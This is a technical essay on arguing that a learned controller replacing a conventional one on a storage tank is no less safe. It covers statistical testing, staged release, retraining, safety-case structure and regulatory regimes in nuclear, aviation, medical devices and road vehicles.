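The tank's owner already knows the old controller's rate, 0.1 demands a year, so only *c* is in question. Suppose the safety case allows up to 0.15 demands a year and requires 95 per cent confidence. In the worst case, the new controller's rate is exactly 0.1 with probability *c* and just above 0.15 otherwise. Each plant-year without a demand multiplies the odds in the new controller's favour by only e^0.05, or about 1.05.

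| Confidence that the learned controller is no worse | Plant-years without a demand to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 80% | 31 |
| 50% | 59 |
| No such belief (ordinary zero-failure rule) | 20 |

The belief reduces the testing needed only if *c* is above about 87 per cent. If the safety case permitted no margin, no failure-free run could raise the confidence above *c*, because controllers with rates of 0.1 and 0.1001 produce almost identical records.

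Some of the usual reasons for a high *c* don't apply to a learned controller. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a conservative value when a programmer fixes a bug in existing software, since fixes help more often than they harm. A learned controller is not a corrected version of the old one, and nobody has shown that training produces more reliable controllers than writing rules does. Past projects might help, but it would take many of them to support a high *c*. If 20 out of 20 earlier replacements turned out no worse, the owner could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 86 per cent of such replacements are no worse. Supporting a figure of 99 per cent at the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row.

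A direct comparison is more promising. The owner could run both controllers in a simulator through the same 3,000 disturbances and count those in which only the learned one lets the level reach 3.93 metres. If there are none, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that such cases make up less than one disturbance in 1,000. At 50 disturbances a year, there could still be up to 0.05 new controller failures a year, before the switch stops any of them. The comparison also covers only what the simulator represents.

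The design can provide the strongest grounds for the argument. Suppose the old controller still moves the valve, and the learned component only chooses a set point between 2.8 and 3.0 metres. Every surge then starts from the old level or lower. The new arrangement should be no worse, whatever the old rate was, except for disturbances from changing the set point. Limiting how fast the set point can move would keep these small. Restricting the learned component this way loses some efficiency but makes the safety argument much easier.

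### Running the new controller in parallel

Before letting the learned controller move the valve, the owner can run it in shadow mode on live sensor readings and record what it would have done. This reveals crashes, missing inputs, late outputs and strange responses to real sensor faults at almost no risk. As with a replay of old records, the controller's outputs do not affect the plant, so its errors cannot build up and the trial does not count as plant-years of operation.

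The owner can get more from the trial by starting a simulation from each recorded state and letting the learned controller run the simulated tank for an hour. Frequent restarts keep the simulation close to the real plant, but an hour is too short to reveal errors that take 13 hours to fill the tank. Some runs should therefore last for days.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a safety monitor brakes and the car stays safe, the outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking from inputs recorded before the intervention, and the answer depends on a model. They recommend logging the software version, the full input and the operating conditions each time the monitor makes a decision.

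They also show that a log that records only "failure", without distinguishing a missed danger from a false alarm, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The tank's log should therefore show whether each switch at 3.93 metres was needed, and include the occasions when the switch should have acted but did not.

### Staged release

When the learned controller takes over, the owner can start with one tank and add others as it builds a record of safe operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast the owner can expand its use. They work with the probability of completing the next stage without a mishap, rather than a failure rate. The assessor supplies one prior belief, the probability that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap.

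Suppose that this probability is 82 per cent and that the next stage is as long as all operation so far. A very faulty system would already have failed, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next stage too. The most dangerous faulty system has about an even chance of surviving the past and an even chance of failing in the next stage. The chance of a mishap is then

(0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5) ≈ 5 per cent

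The table gives the prior belief needed for longer and shorter stages.

| Length of next stage, as a multiple of past operation | Prior belief needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

A good record can justify a short next stage even if the assessor had little confidence in the system's safety beforehand. But if the next stage is 100 times as long as the record, the record adds very little, because the assessor needs to be almost as confident before seeing the record as after.

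These multiples refer to operating time, which a growing fleet accumulates at an increasing rate. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time elapsed. A record that supports five times as much operation then supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as much calendar time. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run in a restricted site such as a mine for two years, and then ten more join each month. The period for which the operator can be 95 per cent confident of no mishap drops to ten months. If only three vehicles join each month for the first year, it stays above 15 months.

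Suppose the tank's owner is 80 per cent confident that the controller's rate is no more than 0.02 demands a year, and treats a controller that good as almost fault-free over short stages. To have a 90 per cent chance of no demand in each stage, the owner can make each stage three times as long as all previous operation. One tank runs for a month, then three tanks for a month, then 12. By the third stage, a controller that just meets the goal would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a demand, so treating it as fault-free becomes less accurate.

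The early stages may still be riskier than leaving the old controller in place. Over three plant-months the old controller has a 2.5 per cent chance of causing a demand, whereas the scheme allows up to 10 per cent. In the first month there is no record to rely on, and the chance of a demand could be as high as 20 per cent. This is tolerable on the tank because the trip stops all but one demand in 1,000. On a public road there may be no equivalent of the trip, and the people exposed to the first stage have not agreed to it.

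The order of the stages also matters, because a record from easy conditions cannot support a "no worse" argument about harder ones. Owners naturally begin with easy conditions, such as steady inflow and an engineer in the control room. If the first tank instead gets more surges and cold starts than normal, with staff standing by, good results there support a claim about ordinary operation.

Bishop and colleagues accept that a single mishap destroys this kind of confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. Their calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. So for road vehicles that are updated often, it covers only the short periods between updates, unless the company can show that each update leaves the vehicle no less safe.

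### Retraining, drift and continuous learning

Some changes void nearly all earlier evidence and others very little. On the tank, the owner might sort them as follows.

| Change | What the earlier record still supports |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even with slightly more data | A "no worse" claim about the new version, at whatever *c* the owner can defend |
| New processor running the same weights | Nearly everything, if outputs match on recorded inputs and arrive as quickly |
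| New type of level sensor | Little about sensor faults, until tests show how the new type fails |
| Wider operating domain | Claims about the old domain only |
| New mix of familiar conditions | The rate in each condition, from which the owner can recalculate the total |
| Inlet valve that takes more than 30 seconds to close | Nothing about the switch at 3.93 metres |
| Same gauge used to calibrate controller and trip | The trip's own record, but not its independence from the controller |

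Developers who retrain a component after a failure believe they have removed the cause. Salako and Muhammad, in their 2025 paper, cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep counting the failure and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the old record and start again. Suppose a demand occurs five years into the tank's 30-year test. A fresh count would need 30 more years without a demand, but with one demand on the record the ordinary rule needs 48 years in total, or 43 more. If the demand came in year 25, the ordinary rule would need only 23 more, so the fresh count would be stricter. Retraining may have helped, changed nothing or made things worse, so the owner should use whichever rule requires more years.

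Drift changes the failure rate even without a new release, as the valve wears, deposits build up on the sensor and the plant's customers change their orders. The owner can compare each year's results with those of previous years for each operating condition, and stop counting results from before a clear change. Drift detectors can prompt that review.

A controller that keeps learning in service combines both problems. If 40 tanks share a controller that updates every week, each version collects only 0.77 plant-years before the next replaces it, so the owner would have to rely on the update process. Even if each update has a 99 per cent chance of being no worse than the previous version, and the updates are independent, the chance that none of a year's 52 updates makes the controller worse is only 59 per cent. It is much easier to collect data continuously, train offline and release a frozen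 version once or twice a year. Adelard's advice to repeat all the tests after retraining is then at least practical.

### What to monitor, and when to withdraw the controller

Demands on the trip matter most, but they are too rare to give early warning. Suppose ten tanks use the learned controller and the predicted rate in the safety case is one demand a year across all ten. There would have to be at least four demands in a year to show, at the 5 per cent significance level, that the true rate was higher than predicted. If the true rate doubled, that would happen in only 14 per cent of years.

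Counting switches at 3.93 metres is more useful. If the safety case allows one switch per tank each year, ten tanks should have about ten a year in total. An owner who withdraws the controller when the year's count reaches 16 would do so wrongly in 5 per cent of years at the allowed rate, and would detect a doubled rate within a year 84 per cent of the time. The owner should also count how often the level passes 3.5 metres, which should give still earlier warning. Both counts should be kept separately for each condition, as Herd and colleagues do.

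Some events should lead to withdrawal at once, without waiting for a count:

- The level reaches the trip point because the switch or fallback did not work.
- A fault affects both the controller's sensor and the trip.
- The valve takes more than 30 seconds to close in its regular test.
- The controller breaks a property that the owner had proved, which means that an assumption of the proof is false.

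Every tank runs the same weights, so the owner should withdraw the learned controller from all of them, not only the one with the problem. Withdrawal is easy on this plant because the old controller is still installed and operators use it regularly. An owner who had removed it would be under pressure to explain away each warning. The rules should also state in advance who can put the learned controller back into service and what evidence that person needs, because a week without further trouble is almost no evidence.

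### Approving changes in advance

If every retraining needed a new approval, owners might leave a flawed version in service to avoid the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device, and later make the changes the plan covers without a new submission. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022.

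In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of devices that use AI for a three-part plan for changes. The manufacturer describes each planned change specifically, sets out how it will develop, test and release the change, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. The second part covers the data, the retraining method, the acceptance limits and how users will learn about the update. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a version that misses an acceptance limit or a change outside the plan's terms, such as a new intended use.

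The law also limits the gradual loss of safety that repeated comparisons can allow. When another manufacturer wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with such a plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with a later one.

Under a plan for the tank, the owner could retrain the same network on new records up to twice a year. Each version would need a new closed-loop proof and would have to pass both test cases that the developers have never seen and the paired comparison with the old controller. It would also go through staged release again. The plan would not cover new inputs, a wider operating domain or any change to the switch or the trip. Every version would be judged against the original limit of 0.1 demands a year, not against the previous version.

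Advance approval settles which evidence the owner must collect, but the owner still has to collect it. At two versions a year, 40 tanks are too few to finish the 30-plant-year test on one version before the next replaces it. The owner would have to retrain less often, justify a high *c* for each new version, or limit the learned component's authority so that a bad version could do little harm.

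## Assembling the safety case and judging it

The tank's owner now has operating records, simulations, proofs and design calculations. None of them shows directly that the tank will overfill no more often than before, because one overfill in 10,000 years is too rare to observe. The safety case has to connect this evidence to that claim.

The argument is a tree, with the claim about the whole system at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches. A claim must be a statement that could turn out false, such as "the trip's pfd is at most 0.001". An assumption is something the writer takes as true without proof, such as the share of operation that will be cold starts. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions, context and the strategy for splitting a claim.

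A safety case can contain true evidence and still reach a false conclusion. For example, a record of 40 plant-years without a demand shows little if someone has retrained the controller since. Writers therefore record objections, called defeaters. An objection may attack the claim ("the level reached the trip point in March"), the evidence ("the demand counter was disconnected for two months") or the step between them ("these tanks had no cold starts"). The writer can answer an objection with more evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the objection open and explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have developed an approach called Assurance 2.0 since 2020, want developers to search for objections deliberately, because people tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe.

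### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for building the learned component's part of the case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages, which developers work through alongside the development itself. On the tank they might look like this:

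1. Scoping. The developers state what the component does, where it will work and which hazards it can contribute to. The tank's component sets the inlet valve, and its failures can bring the level to 3.93 metres.
2. Requirements. They translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model, and argue that the two are equivalent. One of these might be that the valve is never more than 20 per cent open between 3.8 and 3.9 metres.
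3. Data management. The data replace a detailed specification, so they need requirements too, such as a minimum number of surges and cold starts.
4. Model learning. The developers record how they chose and trained the model, and why the result should meet the requirements.
5. Model verification. They check the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Deployment. They check that the component still meets the system's requirements once it is connected to the real sensors, valve and switch.

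Developers often have to go back to earlier stages. For example, if verification reveals a condition in which the controller breaks a requirement, they may need to change the requirement (stage 2) and collect more data (stage 3).

Scoping comes first because the same error can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which may read a road sign correctly but misjudge its position, when the sign applies only to traffic leaving at the next junction. If the car then stops on the main carriageway, it may cause a crash, even though its reading would pass a test of sign recognition alone.

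AMLAS supplies an argument template for each stage, with blanks for the details of the system. Templates save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. The method starts from the system's hazard analysis and mainly covers supervised learning in which training stops before deployment. For the tank, AMLAS would produce only the branch of the argument about the learned controller, and the owner would have to add the branches about the trip.

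### The tank's case

In the list below, "measured" marks a number that someone counted or timed on the real equipment, "assumed" marks one that the owner takes as true and must keep checking, and "judged" marks an engineer's estimate. The results are invented.

- Claim 1: The tank overfills no more than 0.0001 times a year, as with the old controller. The old figure is 0.1 demands a year (measured) times a trip pfd of 0.001 (judged).
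  - Claim 1.1: The trip faces no more than 0.075 demands a year.
    - Evidence: Forty tanks ran the same frozen version for a year without a demand (measured). At any higher rate, the chance of such a record would be below 5 per cent.
    - Evidence: The level reached 3.93 metres 12 times, and the switch and fallback stopped the rise every time (measured).
    - Assumption: Cold starts stay at 2 per cent of operation (assumed). Operators count them every month.
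    - Objection: Twelve of the tanks share four supply lines, three to a line, and get the same surges. Still open.
  - Claim 1.2: The trip fails on no more than 12 in 10,000 of these demands.
    - Claim 1.2.1: The trip's own pfd is at most 0.001 (judged). Evidence: failure records of similar parts, and maintenance records showing that nobody has altered the trip.
    - Claim 1.2.2: At most one demand in 5,000 comes with a fault that also blinds the trip (judged). Evidence: drawings showing a float switch for the trip and a radar sensor for the controller, and calibration records signed by different technicians.
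    - Objection: The learned controller might raise the level too fast for the trip. Answer: The fully open valve passes 20 litres a second (measured), so the level cannot rise faster than 2 millimetres a second, and the trip acts in time at that speed (measured).
  - Claim 1.3: Claims 1.1 and 1.2 stay true in service.
    - Evidence: Written procedures require a frozen network, a monthly test of the inlet valve, and withdrawal from every tank if a test fails.
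    - Assumption: The valve closes within 30 seconds between tests (assumed).

Multiplying the limits in claims 1.1 and 1.2 gives 0.075 × 0.0012, or 0.00009 overfills a year, which is just within the target. The case misses the target if the owner accepts the open objection and counts each shared supply line as one tank. The record then shrinks from 40 plant-years to 32, which raises the limit on demands to 0.094 a year and the limit on overfills to 0.00011. To meet the target again, the owner needs 36 plant-years, or about six and a half more weeks without a demand.

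Errors in some of the judged numbers matter more than errors in others. If the trip's own pfd were really 0.002, the tank would have overfilled 0.0002 times a year with the old controller and would overfill about 0.00017 times a year with the new one. The absolute figure would be wrong, but the tank would still be no less safe than before. An error in claim 1.2.2 is more serious. If one demand in 1,000 came with a shared fault that the old controller would have handled, the new arrangement would overfill 0.00015 times a year, and the owner could not discover this from a record with no demands in it.

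### Doubt about the argument itself

A reviewer may accept every number in a case and still be unsure that the argument is right. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), worked out how much such doubt can matter. Bev Littlewood is another of the authors. An expert claims that a pfd is no higher than *y*, with a doubt of *x* that the claim is false. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and 1 if it is false:

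worst expected pfd = (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0001, the remaining doubt is 0.01, and the worst expected pfd is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101. That is about a hundred times the claimed figure. Claiming 0.00001 with the same confidence lowers the worst expected pfd only to 0.01001, because nearly all of it comes from the doubt. The expert would have to be 99.91 per cent sure that the pfd is below 0.0001 for a plant's safety case to use a pfd of 0.001 for this system.

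Bishop and colleagues were testing reasoning they had met during the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The original requirement for its software-based protection system was a pfd of 0.0001. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, so engineers reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the simpler secondary system. Some people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident of 0.0001, they could treat 0.001 as certain. The formula shows that confidence in 0.0001 does not by itself justify that certainty.

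A short test again excludes the worst systems. For this expert, 100 demands without a failure reduce the bound from 0.0101 to 0.00014. But testing cannot remove doubt about whether the tests are valid. After 4,602 demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99 per cent confident that a pfd is below 0.001, provided the demands represented real use and the checking program detected every failure. If the assessor has a 5 per cent doubt that both conditions held, the confidence may be only 94 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would not raise it above 95 per cent.

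Doubts also add up across a case. After weighing the tank's evidence, an assessor might give a 5 per cent chance that claim 1.1 is false, 1 per cent for claim 1.2.1 and 4 per cent for claim 1.2.2. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 10 per cent, even if the doubts are connected. So the assessor can be at least 90 per cent confident in the figure of 0.00009 overfills a year, for as long as claim 1.3 holds. But suppose that overfills could reach 0.01 a year if one of those claims were false. The expected frequency could then be

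0.9 × 0.00009 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011 overfills a year

That is 11 times the target, and it follows from the same beliefs. The owner therefore has to state in the safety case whether they are promising a frequency at a given confidence or an expected frequency. To promise an expected frequency of 0.0001 a year, the owner would have to show that overfills stay below about 0.00019 a year even if one of the three claims is wrong.

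#### Kinds of assurance uncertainty

Burton and Herd (2023) use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. They sort it into four levels, taken from the economist Sheila Dow.

| Level | Source of doubt | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | Surges arrive at unpredictable times |
| 2 | Limited confidence in a measured number | Forty plant-years leave a range of possible demand rates |
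| 3 | Evidence that may be incomplete or may not fit the claim | The 40 tanks may have had an unusually mild year |
| 4 | Limited knowledge of how the system works | Some cause of overfilling may be missing from the analysis |

At each level, the doubt can range from none to complete ignorance. It is mild if the assessor knows enough to make a precise judgement, and severe if only a partial one is possible. Burton and Herd regard an argument as strong if the doubt is no more than mild at all four levels. A long test can make the doubt at level 2 very small without reducing it at levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd consider the gap between the estimated and actual failure rate especially sensitive to doubt at those two levels, where numbers are also hardest to justify.

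### Whether to put a number on confidence

Bishop and colleagues want assessors to state their confidence as a probability. At Sizewell, nobody could say how confident the assessors were in the figure of 0.001, or how confident the regulator needed them to be. Standards gave little help. IEC 61508 set failure-rate bands for its integrity levels but didn't say how sure an assessor should be that a system falls within one. A British study group chaired by Bishop or a co-author discussed adding "as confident as reasonably practicable" as a companion to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but the idea had not been adopted when Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper.

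In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and showed that the methods could give implausible results. One problem is that the result can depend on how the writer divides the argument. If an argument has 20 steps and the assessor assigns a 1 per cent doubt to each, the total doubt could be 20 per cent. If the writer splits each step in two and the assessor assigns a 1 per cent doubt to each half, the total could be 40 per cent, although the plant is unchanged. A consistent assessor would assign a smaller doubt to each half, but few people can tell 99 per cent confidence from 99.5 per cent by judgement alone.

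Another method is to express confidence in the safety case as the number of objections its writer has answered, such as nine out of 12. This avoids invented probabilities, but one unanswered objection about a shared sensor could matter more than the other 11 together.

The alternative is to judge each step in words. In a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011, the writer adds a separate confidence argument wherever the case relies on context, evidence or an inference. In it, the writer gives the reasons for believing that point, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are tolerable. This makes weak steps easy to find, but a reviewer who accepts 20 small doubts one by one cannot tell whether they are tolerable together.

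Burton and Herd conclude that a safety case needs quantitative evidence inside a qualitative argument, which seems right for the tank. The rough total of 10 per cent is useful because it shows that doubt could dominate the expected frequency, but someone still has to inspect the radar sensor and float switch to find out whether they share a fault.

A second line of argument can reduce doubt, and a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, once recommended using two diverse arguments. The tank's owner could support claim 1.1 with both the operating record and a closed-loop proof. If the doubts about them were 5 and 10 per cent and were independent, the chance that both arguments fail would be 0.5 per cent. But both assume that the plant will keep storing the same liquid. If there is a 3 per cent chance that this assumption is false, and both arguments would then fail, the chance that both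 fail is at least 3 per cent.

### How nuclear regulators judge such cases

ONR's sandbox found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses of AI could not fit British nuclear regulation, but whether each use is safe enough will depend on its detailed design. Two of the examples show that a performance target can leave out a lot.

In the first, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want a neural network to inspect radiographs of welds. One component would separate clear images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would check only a sample of the decisions. The target is the industry standard of a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95 per cent confidence. Meeting it would not show that the system is no worse than the radiographers. If they find 97 per cent of actionable defects, a network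 that finds 90 per cent would miss more than three times as many. The developers had also trained and tested the models without any images of normal welds, so those tests cannot show how often the system would reject a good weld.

In the second example, from waste sorting, an AI component would pick out certain items by sight, and a conventional gamma detector would then check them for radioactivity. The present manual process assigns waste with zero errors, and the aim is to match that at higher speed. The network currently detects about 80 per cent of the items it should pick out, so it would miss about ten in a batch containing 50. The gamma detector verifies the items that the AI has identified, so a reviewer would need to know what happens to the other ten. The reviewer would also need to know how many items the zero-error figure is based on, because zero errors in 3,000 items is compatible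 with an error rate of one in 1,000.

ONR expects owners to compare the AI with alternatives over the plant's whole life, but acknowledges that there is often little real-world data for this. It suggests strict controls at first, which the owner can relax as experience grows. It wants owners to assess what each change affects, but accepts that not every change needs complete revalidation. Adelard's advice to repeat all the testing after retraining is stricter, and safer for a network whose outputs may all have shifted. ONR also expects owners to understand a supplier's AI well enough to challenge it, which may be difficult if the supplier treats its training data as a trade secret.

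### Aviation rules and the unfinished standard

Aviation grades equipment by the harm its failure could do, from design assurance level A for catastrophic failures down to D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. EASA also does not lower a component's level merely because it is part of a larger system.

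In November 2025, EASA published its first AI rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to the agency's account, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers would have to define the operational domain, show that the training and test data represent it, and monitor performance in service. Systems would not be allowed to learn during operation. EASA expects the proposal to "maintain the current level of safety", and in a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Comments closed in March, and the agency had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each branch of aviation.

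Much of the argument depends on the operational domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain states where the component must work and guides the choice of training data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA's guidance requires developers to show complete coverage of the domain, with no critical gaps. The tank's owner would have to show which of the 97,000 unrecorded combinations of conditions are impossible or harmless, and collect data for the rest.

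In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance, not law. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "Level 3" systems, where a person may be supervising remotely or not at all. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". It also describes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. This rule would bring into certification the third sense of "no less safe", in which risks removed outweigh risks added. The tank's controller would gain nothing from the rule, because the controller removes so little risk.

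Industry and regulators have been writing a joint standard for learned components since 2019. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European partner EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to supervised learning that stops before deployment, up to level C. The draft leaves out information security and human factors. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the standard missed its planned publication date of June 2026. A late-October copy of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

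The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished component. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA wants applicants to specify and demonstrate, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. A well-run process can still produce a bad network, so direct evidence of this kind is more useful to an assessor than evidence about the process. The direct evidence still has to be gathered under the right operating conditions, which a good process helps to ensure.

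#### A cruise-level adviser

The FAA has worked through one real case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and the function is only at level D.

Collins submitted a paper describing the network, its operational domain, its training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved document. The network had to meet the same standard as conventional software at its level.

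This is Collins's own account, since Cofer works there, but it does show that a regulator can fit a learned component into existing rules. The case was favourable because the original algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, which gives the network a nearly complete specification. The tank's controller has no such reference, and it moves a valve without human approval.

### Road vehicles, and what each regime leaves open

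For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in low sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety requirements, define the range of inputs it must handle, and assemble an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not ready for a full standard.

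| Source | Uncertainty | Operating domain | Residual risk | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR's sandbox | Stricter controls until experience grows | Reassessment for each new use | ALARP over the plant's whole life | How much evidence each use needs |
| EASA's proposal and guidance | Measurable limits on errors with new inputs | Written domain, with data that cover it | No reduction in present safety | Methods of proof, and rules for each branch of aviation |
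| ARP6983/ED-324 draft | Performance thresholds and accepted errors | Data requirements that follow from the system's needs | Limits from the usual aircraft safety assessment | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, security and human factors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence and reasoning in an assurance argument | Defined range of inputs | Criteria from the vehicle's safety requirements | Numerical targets for a particular function |

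None of the four gives a general method for turning doubt about an argument into a failure rate. An owner who follows one of them still has to propose a figure and defend it.

### What an assessor should check

An assessor rarely has time to repeat the developers' work, but many faults leave traces in the documents.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The comparison has no real baseline | The case claims "equivalent safety" but gives no old failure rate, or relies on "no significant difference" |
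| The evidence belongs to another version | The network's version number in the test report differs from the one in the release record |
| The tests do not represent use | Every condition has the same number of test cases, and nobody cites a plant log |
| The developers reused the final test | Several reports use the same test cases, and the safety case cites only the last |
| An error rate per output has become a failure rate | The units change from "per image" to "per hour" with no calculation in between |
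| A confidence score has become a probability | A figure such as 0.999 comes from the network's output, with no count of errors |
| Two safeguards are not independent | The case multiplies two pfds, but the drawings show a common sensor or power supply |
| A monitor gets too much credit | The case gives its detection rate but not its false alarms or response time |
| The operator has too little time | The case claims a human response, but the timeline leaves four minutes for it |
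| Nobody checks an assumption | It appears in the analysis but not in the operating or maintenance instructions |
| The search for objections was superficial | The developers raised and closed every objection themselves, shortly before submission |
| Doubt has disappeared | A test report gives a limit at 95 per cent confidence, and the top-level calculation treats it as certain |

The assessor can decide where to start by changing each number in turn and recalculating the result. For the tank, removing eight of the 40 plant-years raises the calculated overfill rate by 25 per cent. Raising the share of demands with a shared fault from one in 5,000 to one in 100 makes the rate about nine times higher. The assessor should therefore read the calibration records for the radar sensor and the float switch before spending weeks on the neural network.
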